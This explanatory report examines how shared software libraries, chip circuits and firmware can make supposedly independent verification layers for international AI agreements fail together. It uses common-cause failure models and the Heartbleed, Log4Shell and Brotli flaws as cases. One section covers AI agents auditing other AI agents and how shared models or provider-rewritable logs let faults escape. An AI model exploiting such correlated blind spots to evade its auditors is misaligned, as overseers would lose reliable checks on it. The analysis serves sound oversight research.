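# Hidden shared dependencies in AI verification software and hardware

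## What is being verified, and why several layers are used

Verification is how one party to an international agreement checks whether another is following the rules. An agreement on artificial intelligence would set rules for how companies and governments train and use large AI models. Most proposals combine several verification methods so that one can catch a violation that another misses. This works only if the methods can fail independently. They may not, because products from different makers often contain the same software library, circuit design or firmware (the low-level software that runs a device). A single flaw in a shared part can disable several checks at once.

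### Rules on AI and the reasons to check them

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list rules that an agreement might contain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. Developers might have to test their largest models regularly for dangers to international security, or withhold a model from wide deployment while tests show unmanageable risks. Other rules might require states to disclose their models, share access to them or limit military versions.

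Each of these rules can be translated into a statement about models, data and code. A halt, for instance, forbids further training and further deployment. Both would leave traces, because training would create a new and more capable model and deployment would create new outputs from the risky one. Most of the work of verifying any of these rules is therefore finding out which models, data and code the other party used and running the agreed tests on them. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. They call the party being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In a treaty between two states, each state would play both roles.

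Rivals have reason to want such checks because a state that slows its AI work while a competitor carries on may lose ground. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint therefore makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. They point to the last years of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened what negotiators could realistically agree on and so helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China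 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could expand what the two countries can cooperate on.

The weights of a leading model (the numbers it acquires in training) are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a prover will want to demonstrate compliance without revealing them. This rules out the simplest check, which is to let the verifier look at everything. The remaining methods all have weaknesses, which is why Harack and colleagues expect states to combine them.

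### The six layers

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four claims:

- The prover really did the training and other computing that it declared.
- The declared models, data and code satisfy the rule.
- Known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
- No large data centres, or equivalent collections of chips, are hidden.

A violator will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so a method that covers only three of the four leaves a gap. They define a verification layer as a set of similar methods that covers all four claims and is meant to verify compliance even if the other layers fail. They describe six layers and call them "largely independent".

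One layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. When a chip starts up, its root of trust, the small part that holds its keys and checks the first code it runs, accepts only software with an approved digital signature. That software can then record which model, code and data the chip processed, and sign the record. A device's signed statement about its hardware and software is called an attestation. Many chips also have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. A verifier could run tests on a secret model inside a TEE without either side seeing the other's material. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but its security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this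 type. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, so they may have to replace the chip.

Network taps avoid this problem by moving the check to a separate device, which copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares this sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. But engineers would have to redesign networking hardware that is proprietary or sits in the same package as the AI chip to tap every link between chips. A tap further from the chips captures less data but is easier to install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, describes this approach, applied to the link between a data centre and the outside world.

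Another layer combines analog sensors with re-running workloads. Power meters and similar instruments let the verifier estimate how much computing a data centre did. The verifier also repeats randomly chosen segments of the declared training on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured, and compares the results. If the segments match but the declared work accounts for much less computing than the meters indicate, the chips were also doing something else. The estimate is imprecise, so a small violation could fall within its margin of error and go undetected.

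The remaining three layers draw on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, and meet the verifier regularly in person. In interviews, staff may unintentionally reveal a violation. National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation. All three depend on large groups being hard to keep silent. Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models, for example, credits 1,254 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people involved could fall as AI takes over more of the research.

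Other plans mix methods in a similar way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include checks built into chips, the same four include checks by external devices, and five include protections for whistleblowers.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that a determined state could bypass the three technical layers until research has advanced much further. Only the layers that rely on people could begin at short notice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judge that the great majority of approaches need years of research before use, though physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre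 computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

The equipment is also too early in development for anyone to confirm that the layers are "largely independent." Baker and colleagues sort methods into layers by their assumptions and trade-offs, but two layers with very different assumptions may still run on devices that contain the same parts. Nobody can check this until there are products to take apart, though their makers can still choose which parts to use.

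### Cryptographic proofs of computation

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes another technique, which relies on mathematical proof instead of a trusted device. The proof generator, a program on the prover's side, first commits the prover to the model's weights with a short fingerprint, so that the prover cannot change them later. It then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations and produces a short proof that it has values satisfying all of them, without revealing those values. A proof checker on the verifier's side confirms the result in between milliseconds and a few seconds. Some developers build this technique into a zkVM, software that runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly.

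Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. According to a survey by Xia and colleagues, proving a single pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters (also called weights) takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, takes about a thousand times the step's ordinary computing time. The survey also includes a much faster system from the company Attestable, which handles 53 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second with a 31-billion-parameter model on one processor, although the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, still classes proofs for the largest models as needing research and development, and found none among the products of the four vendors it examined.

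The guarantee is useful for verification because it does not depend on trusting a chip maker. It does depend on the proof generator and the proof checker being correct, and both are software with their own components. A proof also covers only the computation the prover chose to prove. It can support the first two of the verifier's four claims, but it gives no information about a data centre the prover never declared.

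### How two brands come to contain one part

Programmers usually build products partly from libraries, which are ready-made collections of code for common jobs such as encrypting a connection or unpacking a compressed file. A dependency is a part made by someone else that a product needs in order to work. Libraries have dependencies too, and a dependency that arrives through another one is called transitive. A product can therefore contain code that its developers never chose and may not know about. Two companies that pick different web servers for their products may still ship the same encryption library if both servers depend on it.

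Code also spreads by copying. Developers sometimes paste a library's source code into their own project, creating a vendored copy. When the library's maintainers fix a flaw, someone has to fix the vendored copy separately. Another common source of copied code is a reference implementation, which standards bodies and researchers publish to show how their methods work. Vendors often reuse this code in products.

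Chip designers work in much the same way. A modern chip is too complicated for most companies to design entirely themselves, so they use ready-made circuit designs, called intellectual property (IP) cores, for functions such as a small processor or a memory controller. They license these cores or take them from an open project, then add their own circuits, and a factory manufactures the complete chip. The name on the package is that of the company selling the chip, and a buyer cannot tell from it who designed the blocks inside.

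Suppose one company makes a network tap and another makes the unit that records power readings. They use chips of different brands, but both brands contain the same licensed root-of-trust circuit. If that circuit accepts software it should reject, both devices are open to tampering, and the verifier may lose two layers at once. Engineers call the failure of several parts for the same reason a common-cause failure. Even a small chance of one can outweigh the benefit of adding another layer.

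### Three meanings of diversity

In redundancy planning, the word "diversity" covers three different properties. Vendor diversity means that different companies supply the products. Method diversity means that the checks gather evidence in different ways, for example through a power meter and an interview. Component diversity means that the products share no parts.

A system can have any of these without the others. Two power meters from competing companies offer vendor diversity, but they use one method and may run the same firmware. A network tap and a power meter use different methods even if a single company makes both from the same chips. With their six layers, Baker and colleagues mainly argue for method diversity. They also suggest that the verifier could use vendor diversity by running the same computation on devices from several suppliers, so that a backdoor (a hidden means of control)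 in one device would show up as a mismatch in the results. However, if all the devices contain the same compromised circuit, they may all give the same wrong answer.

An auditor who traces components, usually starting from a bill of materials (a list of the components in a product), checks only component diversity. The auditor can find that two devices contain the same library, but will not find that two methods rely on the same false assumption, or that two teams made the same mistake in code they wrote separately.

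### N-version programming

Software engineers have studied mistakes of that last sort for decades through a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, the versions run side by side, and the system adopts the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 airliner. The expected gain in reliability rests on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

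*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions shared no code except a short function for comparing numbers, supplied by the experimenters. The experimenters ran every version on a million random inputs, and 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, where independence would predict about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the common faults were misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead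 of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they answered supporters of the technique who had attacked the study, saying that it examined only one aspect, the statistical independence of failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students and found the same pattern, which they reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to coding agents built on models from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures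 were independent. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on the same inputs, mostly because they computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The vote could correct a mistake made by only one program in a group, but not the circle mistake when two of the three had made it.

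## How a shared part changes the odds that every layer fails

Even programs written separately have some mistakes in common, and if they share code, they also share every mistake in it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly independent calculations that were used to check each other on data from a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same table of constants for interpreting the catalogue's status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. Some of the interpretations were wrong, and the errors were found only in a second pass over the data, partly because someone read the catalogue's documentation.

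In most systems, a shared part is only one of many possible causes of failure, and each layer can also fail for its own reasons. A short calculation shows how much the shared part affects the odds that every layer fails.

### The common-shock model

Suppose k verification layers share a part, and the verifier will act if any layer detects a violation. With probability g, a flaw in the shared part makes every layer miss the violation, an event engineers call a common shock. If no shock occurs, each layer still misses the violation with probability q, independently of the others.

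A single layer can therefore miss in two ways. Either a shock occurs, which has probability g, or no shock occurs and the layer fails on its own, which has probability (1 − g)q. The layer's total probability of missing, p, is the sum:

p = g + (1 − g)q

All k layers miss if a shock occurs, or if no shock occurs and all k fail separately. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so k separate failures have probability qᵏ:

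P(all miss) = g + (1 − g)qᵏ

Since q is less than 1, qᵏ shrinks towards zero as the verifier adds layers, but the first term does not. However many layers contain the shared part, the probability that all of them miss never falls below g.

If three layers each miss 10% of violations independently, all three miss the same violation 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that a shared part makes all three fail together on 2% of violations, while each layer still misses 10% in total. Each layer then misses 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%, of the remaining violations. If those misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05%, of all violations. This is about twenty times the figure for fully independent layers, but testing any single layer would show no difference because its miss rate is still 10%.

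Adding a fourth layer with the same part lowers the chance that every layer misses to only 2.00%, while adding one without it that also misses 10% lowers the chance to about 0.2%. Replacing the part in just one of the original three layers lowers it to about 0.27%, because only two layers then share a weakness. Halving q in all three layers while keeping the shared part leaves the chance at 2.01%.

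The 2% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured g for AI verification equipment.

### The beta factor

The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. In this model it equals g/p, which is 0.2 in the example, so a fifth of each layer's misses come from the shared part. But the shared part accounts for 97% of the cases in which all three layers miss, because three separate failures rarely happen together.

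The idea of common-cause failure comes from reliability engineering, and nuclear safety analysts developed it for reactors with duplicate pumps, valves and generators. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a guide published in 1989 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a common-cause event as two or more components being in a failed state at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause. The definition normally excludes cascades, in which one component's failure brings down the next, because analysts can model those directly. The guide also distinguishes the root cause from the coupling mechanism, which is whatever lets the cause reach several components. For example, a maintenance error is a root cause, and a shared maintenance procedure is a coupling mechanism.

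Analysts liked the beta factor because it needs only a component's overall failure rate, which they could take from general records, and a single fraction. It assumes that a common-cause event disables every component in the group, but reactor records include events that disabled only some. The 1989 NRC guide found the results reasonably accurate for up to three or four redundant components and too pessimistic beyond that. According to NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), reactor operators have largely moved to models that also count events in which only some components fail, but the beta factor can still be useful where data on common-cause failures are scarce.

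Two verification devices may use different versions of the same library, or different functions within it, so that a flaw affects only one of them. Only flaws that affect every layer count toward g.

Wyman and Johnson observed in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread over time, which has helped reactor operators cope with them. Operators can also stagger maintenance, so that a test of one pump reveals an error before a technician repeats it on the next. Identical software in redundant systems, however, can fail in all of them at once. Staggered inspections would therefore help a verifier more against wear in identical sensors than against a flaw in identical firmware.

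Analysts also lack operating data on software common-cause failures, which makes the numbers harder to estimate. Partly for this reason, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to the software of digital control systems. Its version also allows one component to belong to several groups, since it may share one cause of failure with some components and a different cause with others.

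### Risk groups

Real layers can share parts in various combinations, which an auditor can describe with risk groups. A risk group is a set of components whose joint failure defeats every layer, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would also defeat every layer. Reactor analysts call a minimal risk group a minimal cutset.

Suppose a verification system has three layers: a network tap, a power meter and attestation by the AI chips. The tap and the meter contain the same root-of-trust circuit, the AI chips contain a different one, and all three layers use the same library to check digital signatures. The library alone is a minimal risk group, because a flaw in it could defeat all three layers. The two root-of-trust circuits together form another. The library plus either circuit is also a risk group, but not a minimal one, because the library's failure alone would be enough.

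The size of a minimal risk group matters more than the number of groups. If the two root-of-trust circuits each have an independent 2% chance of failing, both fail 0.04% of the time. A shared library with the same 2% chance of failing adds the full 2%. Several single-component groups can also add up to a larger risk. If every layer shares five parts, and each part independently causes a joint miss 1% of the time, then g is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

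The groups also show which common parts an auditor can ignore. In an example from the 1989 NRC guide, an emergency water system has two parallel pipelines fed by one intake pipe, and all three pipes contain the same type of valve. Analysts need not worry much about a common cause disabling both pipeline valves, because it could also disable the intake valve, and that failure alone would stop the water.

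Brand names are a poor guide to these groups. The 2025 NRC handbook warns that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design." It also records a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing, a seal around the pump's shaft, failed both in backup water pumps driven by electric motors and in ones driven by steam turbines. Such cases seem to be uncommon. The handbook lists none that crossed between pump types from 2006 to 2020, and it advises analysts to treat the possibility as an uncertainty instead of calculating its probability from so little data.

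### AI systems that audit other AI systems

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI agents that audit other AI agents, as part of a scheme for grading how independent an audit is. If an auditing agent runs on the same underlying model as the agent it audits, or uses the same tools, safety filters or hosting, a trick that works on one may also work on the other.

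They also estimate how many independent auditors a group is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between two auditors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the auditors always miss the same faults. Then n auditors are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of auditors is worth more than two.

For the three verification layers in the example above, ρ is about 0.18 and the formula gives 2.2 independent layers. This overstates how well the three layers detect violations. The formula comes from survey sampling and describes how precise an average of several opinions is, whereas a verifier needs at least one layer to catch the violation. The chance that all three layers with the shared part miss a violation is 2.05%, compared with only 1% for two independent layers.

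Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each auditor misses 10% of faults. They set the beta factor at 0.90 for auditors that share a model and tools, so at least 9% of faults escape however many of these auditors are used. They set it at 0.46 for auditors from different vendors, which lowers the minimum to 4.6%. A single auditor whose misses were independent of the audited agent's would let 1% escape, less than any number of auditors from either group would.

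Ghanem and Al-Bander describe these parameters as "declared rather than measured". The 0.46 has some empirical basis, but it comes from a different task, in which a panel of nine language models from seven families judged text and provided about as much information as two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, which expects beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. Even with beta factors in that range, between 0.15% and 0.59% of violations would get past all three verification layers, compared with 0.1% if the layers failed independently.

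An average detection rate also overstates how well a system works against an opponent who can choose how to cheat. Ghanem and Al-Bander model four kinds of fault. In one arrangement, a regulator appoints an auditor with a different model but gives it only the logs kept by the audited agent's provider. The auditor catches 46.5% of faults on average, but a violator would choose one of the two kinds that it never catches because they leave no usable trace in logs the provider can rewrite.

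The same reasoning changes the meaning of g in an AI agreement. A prover who knows of a flaw in the shared part can use it every time, so g is better understood as the probability that the prover has found such a flaw. With it, the prover could break the rules ten times without being caught. If flaws instead caused failures at random, a prover who broke the rules ten times would almost certainly be caught at least once.

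### Hard cases

Removing every shared part would still not make the layers independent. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together although they had almost no code in common. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before the experiment, explains mathematically why this should happen.

They imagined drawing programmers at random from a large population. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. They called θ the "intensity of coincident errors", and later researchers call it the difficulty function. Its average over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a typical program. Two programs chosen at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs gives

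P(both fail) = p² + the variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would all fail together if they were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same condition. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither affects the other.

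Small differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of program versions a majority vote needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. A designer who assumed independent failures would order five versions to get the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but seventeen are needed. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distribution of difficulty for this example because no measurements existed.

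The same idea applies to verification, with violations in place of inputs. Suppose that three layers share no parts, and that a tenth of violations are hard to catch. Each layer misses 55% of the hard violations and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but 1.7% of violations get past all three, nearly as many as in the system with the shared part. The table compares this system with the two earlier ones.

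| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared part (g = 2%) | All miss, with no shared part but a hard tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 1.68% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 0.92% |

The last two columns diverge as the number of layers grows. Each added layer has some chance of catching hard violations, so ten layers would reduce the chance that every layer fails to about 0.03%, but with the shared part it would stay at 2%. A difficulty function by itself sets a minimum above zero only if some violations are certain to get past every layer.

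This makes it hard to tell the two causes apart from test results. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that their correlation from the panel of language models fits any floor between zero and 4.6%. A model with hard cases and no shared failure gives the same results for one and two auditors as a model with a shared failure, and differs only from the third auditor onwards. Without a shared failure, three auditors miss 3.2% of faults instead of 4.65%, and nine miss 0.94% instead of 4.64%. Tests on pairs of layers therefore cannot show how much a verifier would gain by removing shared parts. To find out, an auditor has to look inside the devices or test at least three of them together.

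Using different methods can reduce the number of cases that are hard for both layers. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, credits Littlewood and Miller with extending the theory to teams that use different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both fail depends on whether the same cases are hard for both. Suppose again that each of two layers misses 55% of a hard tenth and 5% of everything else, but that their hard tenths do not overlap. Only 0.75% of violations are then missed by both layers, compared with 1% for independent layers. Interviews and power meters might complement each other in this way, because a violation that uses too little computing to show clearly on a meter could still involve many people who could be interviewed.

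The chance that a violation escapes also depends on how the verifier combines the results. If one detection is enough, adding a layer can never make escape more likely. But a verifier who fears false alarms might wait for a majority of layers to agree before accusing a state. Eckhardt and Lee showed that extra versions can then make a miss more likely. If three layers each independently miss a certain violation 60% of the time, a majority misses it 64.8% of the time.

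### One well-tested part or several separate ones

The main objection to avoiding shared parts is that a popular part may be better than its alternatives, because many engineers have examined it and its users have already found many of its defects. Asking each vendor to write its own encryption library could replace one good library with several bad ones.

Simulations give the objection some support. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) modelled attacks on computer networks with uniform and varied software. Diversity did not always improve security, because the result depended heavily on how vulnerable each implementation was. They also found that assuming vulnerabilities were independent overstated the effort an attacker would need.

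Whether the objection holds for verification depends on what the verifier is trying to prevent. Let s be the probability that the shared part has a serious defect, and let d be the same probability for each of n separate parts, whose defects are independent. If a violation escapes only when every part is defective, separate parts fail with probability dⁿ, and sharing is better only if s is smaller than that. Secrets are different, because one defective part may be enough to leak a model's weights. Separate parts then fail with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which rises as n grows. For d = 5%:

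| Number of separate parts | A violation escapes (all defective) | Secrets leak (at least one defective) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

If two layers use separate parts that are each independently defective 5% of the time, both are defective 0.25% of the time. A shared part therefore improves detection only if it is defective less than 0.25% of the time, or less than one-twentieth as often as either separate part. With three layers, it must be defective less than one four-hundredth as often. Sharing improves confidentiality even if the shared part is just as likely to be defective as the others, because at least one of two separate parts is defective 9.75% of the time, compared with 5% for a single shared part.

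Correlated defects weaken the case for separate parts. If a fifth of each part's defects have a common cause, such as an error in the standard that both teams followed, both parts are defective about 1.2% of the time instead of 0.25%. A shared part then gives better detection if it is a little over four times as reliable as each separate part, instead of the twenty times required when defects are independent. Good engineering might achieve a factor of four, but a factor of twenty is harder to demonstrate.

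The conflict between detection and secrecy is worse when the available parts differ in quality. Suppose that two layers use the same good part, which has a 1% chance of a serious defect, and the verifier replaces it in one layer with a weak part that has a 30% chance. If the defects are independent, the probability that both layers are defective falls from 1% to 0.3%, so even a poor alternative improves detection. But the probability that at least one part leaks secrets rises from 1% to about 31%. Diversity therefore adds the least risk in devices that never handle the prover's secrets. For devices that do, the verifier needs alternatives that are both different and good.

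## Flaws in shared libraries: Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the Brotli decoder

AI verification equipment has no record of failures yet, but ordinary software does. Three flaws in popular libraries show how many separately made products a single mistake can reach. Heartbleed was in an encryption library that server software used directly. Log4Shell was in a logging library that most affected Java packages included through another dependency. The Brotli flaw, disclosed in October 2026, was in compression code that many projects had copied into their own. These differences affected who knew they had the faulty code and how quickly they could fix it.

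### Heartbleed: a library used directly

OpenSSL is a free library that uses the standard TLS protocol to encrypt connections to websites, mail servers and other services. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a feature called Heartbeat that lets a computer check that the machine at the other end of a connection is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other side sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so if the sender overstated it, the reply could include up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in memory, such as passwords or the private key that proves a server's identity.

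A product can be open to attack through a function that its makers never use. Most connections did not need Heartbeat, because TLS usually runs on top of another protocol that already does the same job, but operators could not switch it off with a setting. They had to rebuild the library without it or install the corrected version, which OpenSSL's developers released on 7 April 2014.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues measured how far the flaw had spread. From 9 April they repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of public internet addresses. Their scanner sent an empty Heartbeat message, which a correct server should discard. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered with random filler, so the test detected the flaw without reading the server's memory.

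The scanner also had a bug that made it record every server as safe until a test showed otherwise, so servers that did not answer in time were recorded as safe. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers were wrongly recorded as safe. An auditor who scans verification devices could make the same mistake unless the software records "not tested" separately from "safe".

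Many operators had installed the fix before the first scan, so Durumeric and colleagues used indirect evidence to estimate how many sites had originally been vulnerable. They found that 60% of popular sites with encrypted connections (HTTPS) supported Heartbeat and that 91% of those ran web server software known to be vulnerable, which gives an upper limit of 55%. OpenSSL had introduced two newer versions of TLS in the same release as Heartbeat, so they used support for those versions to estimate a lower limit. In a survey made before the disclosure, 32.6% of sites supported them, and 72.7% of these ran vulnerable server software, which gives 24%.

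If two vendors had each independently copied the setup of a random popular site, both would have ended up with the flaw between about 6% and 30% of the time (0.24² and 0.55²). Vendors are likely to share a library this popular unless someone deliberately avoids it.

The flaw also crossed product categories. The rival web servers Apache and Nginx both used OpenSSL, and so did the MySQL and PostgreSQL databases. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, an undercount because they had to identify products by hand from the devices' certificates. The list includes printers, security cameras, storage units, a power monitor called AcquiSuite, and network security devices from the American companies Cisco and Fortinet and the Chinese company Topsec. A network device and a power meter would be obvious choices for two separate verification layers, and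 a buyer who chose them from two rival countries could still have ended up with the same flaw in both.

GnuTLS, Mozilla's NSS and several smaller libraries implemented the same protocol with different code and were not vulnerable to Heartbleed. They either discarded the faulty message or did not support Heartbeat. Microsoft's web server was not vulnerable either. The different code protected users from a mistake in OpenSSL, though it was not necessarily better written, since a library without Heartbeat could not have this bug. A site using different code could still be vulnerable through another part of its system. The first scan found 195 vulnerable sites that ran Microsoft's server, where a separate device in front of the server handled the encryption and used OpenSSL.

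### How quickly operators fixed it

All but five of the 100 most popular sites had installed the Heartbleed fix within 22 hours. Among the million most popular sites, the vulnerable share of those with HTTPS fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, mostly in the first two weeks. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable servers at the first scan. When a few of these companies updated their machines in late April, the share of vulnerable HTTPS servers across the whole internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Shared administration can therefore leave a flaw in many servers at once, or remove it from them.

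Three weeks after Heartbleed's disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of the roughly 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the messages in two waves, so that operators who had not yet received one served as a comparison group. Notified operators patched 47% more often. Many of the others apparently did not know that their servers were vulnerable.

Installing the Heartbleed fix did not protect a site whose private key had already been stolen. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable servers received the fix in that time. One in seven of the sites that replaced a certificate kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

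Some organisations also had more time to fix the flaw. A Google engineer found it on 21 March, and Google corrected its own servers that day but did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook learned of it before the public did, but the network equipment makers Cisco and Juniper did not. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the announcement in traffic recorded at four sites. Almost 700 sources attempted attacks after it, the first within a day.

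### Log4Shell: a library that arrives with other libraries

Log4j was harder to find than OpenSSL, whose users could at least have known that they used it. Java programs use the Log4j library to log events, and much of the logged text, such as user names and error messages, comes from outside the program. In December 2021 the public learned that certain text in a log entry could make Log4j fetch code from another computer and run it. The feature that allowed this was on by default in many versions.

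A week later, Google surveyed Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. It counted 35,863 packages, more than 8% of the total, with at least one version that depended on the affected code. Only about 7,000 of them used it directly. By comparison, the average published flaw affects 2% of Maven Central packages, and the median less than 0.1%.

Google soon had to revise the count. The public record of the flaw had listed both log4j-api, which programs use to submit log messages, and log4j-core, which processes them. The record's editors then clarified that only log4j-core was vulnerable. As of 19 December, Google counted just over 17,000 packages with log4j-core, or about 4%. About half of the packages in the first count had therefore contained only log4j-api. An auditor who compares products by project name can make the same error and report an overlap between products that share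 no dangerous code.

Even 4% is a lot, because a product normally contains many packages. If a product used 20 packages picked at random, the chance that at least one was affected would be 56% (1 − 0.96²⁰). This is a rough guide, because developers do not pick packages at random and Google counted a package as affected even if only one of its versions was. The survey also counted packages in a repository, not the systems that ran them.

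In more than 80% of the packages in the first count, Log4j was a transitive dependency, at least two levels down. It was most often five levels down, and in some cases nine. A developer who read one of these packages' own list of dependencies would not have seen Log4j.

Deep dependency chains also slowed the repair of Log4j, because Java packages usually name one particular version of each dependency. When Log4j's developers released a fix, the maintainers of packages that used it directly had to adopt it and release new versions, then the maintainers of packages that used those had to do the same, and so on up the chain. JavaScript packages more often accept any version within a range, so a fix arrives the next time someone builds the product, but a bad release arrives just as easily.

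About 13% of the packages in the first count had a fixed version in less than a week, which Google attributed to a massive effort by volunteers and companies. But fewer than half of the Maven Central packages affected by earlier critical flaws ever received a fix, and Google expected that fixing every package that used Log4j would take years.

### The Brotli decoder: a library that developers copy

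Brotli is a compression format that Google designed to make web pages load faster. Google also publishes free code for it, including a decoder, which restores compressed data to its original form. The decoder is small, is written in the common language C and needs no other library. According to OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026), this made it easy to add to other projects, and developers copied it into language runtimes (the software that runs programs written in a given language), database engines, font renderers and "plenty of things nobody remembers adding".

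Versions 1.0.3 to 1.2.0 of the Brotli decoder treated one kind of invalid data as incomplete data. They kept storing input after a small buffer was full, which overwrote the memory next to it. This could crash the program, leak memory contents or, in the worst case, let an attacker run their own code. Google released three corrected versions on 21 October 2026. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, issued their own correction the same day.

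Google's release could not fix the copies of the decoder that other projects had included in their own software. On many Linux systems, programs load a single system-wide copy of a library when they start, so updating that copy and restarting the programs repairs all of them. The update does not change these separate, or "vendored", copies. Node.js has one, which is replaced only by installing a new version of Node.js. Containers, which bundle an application with everything it needs, keep the old decoder until someone rebuilds them.

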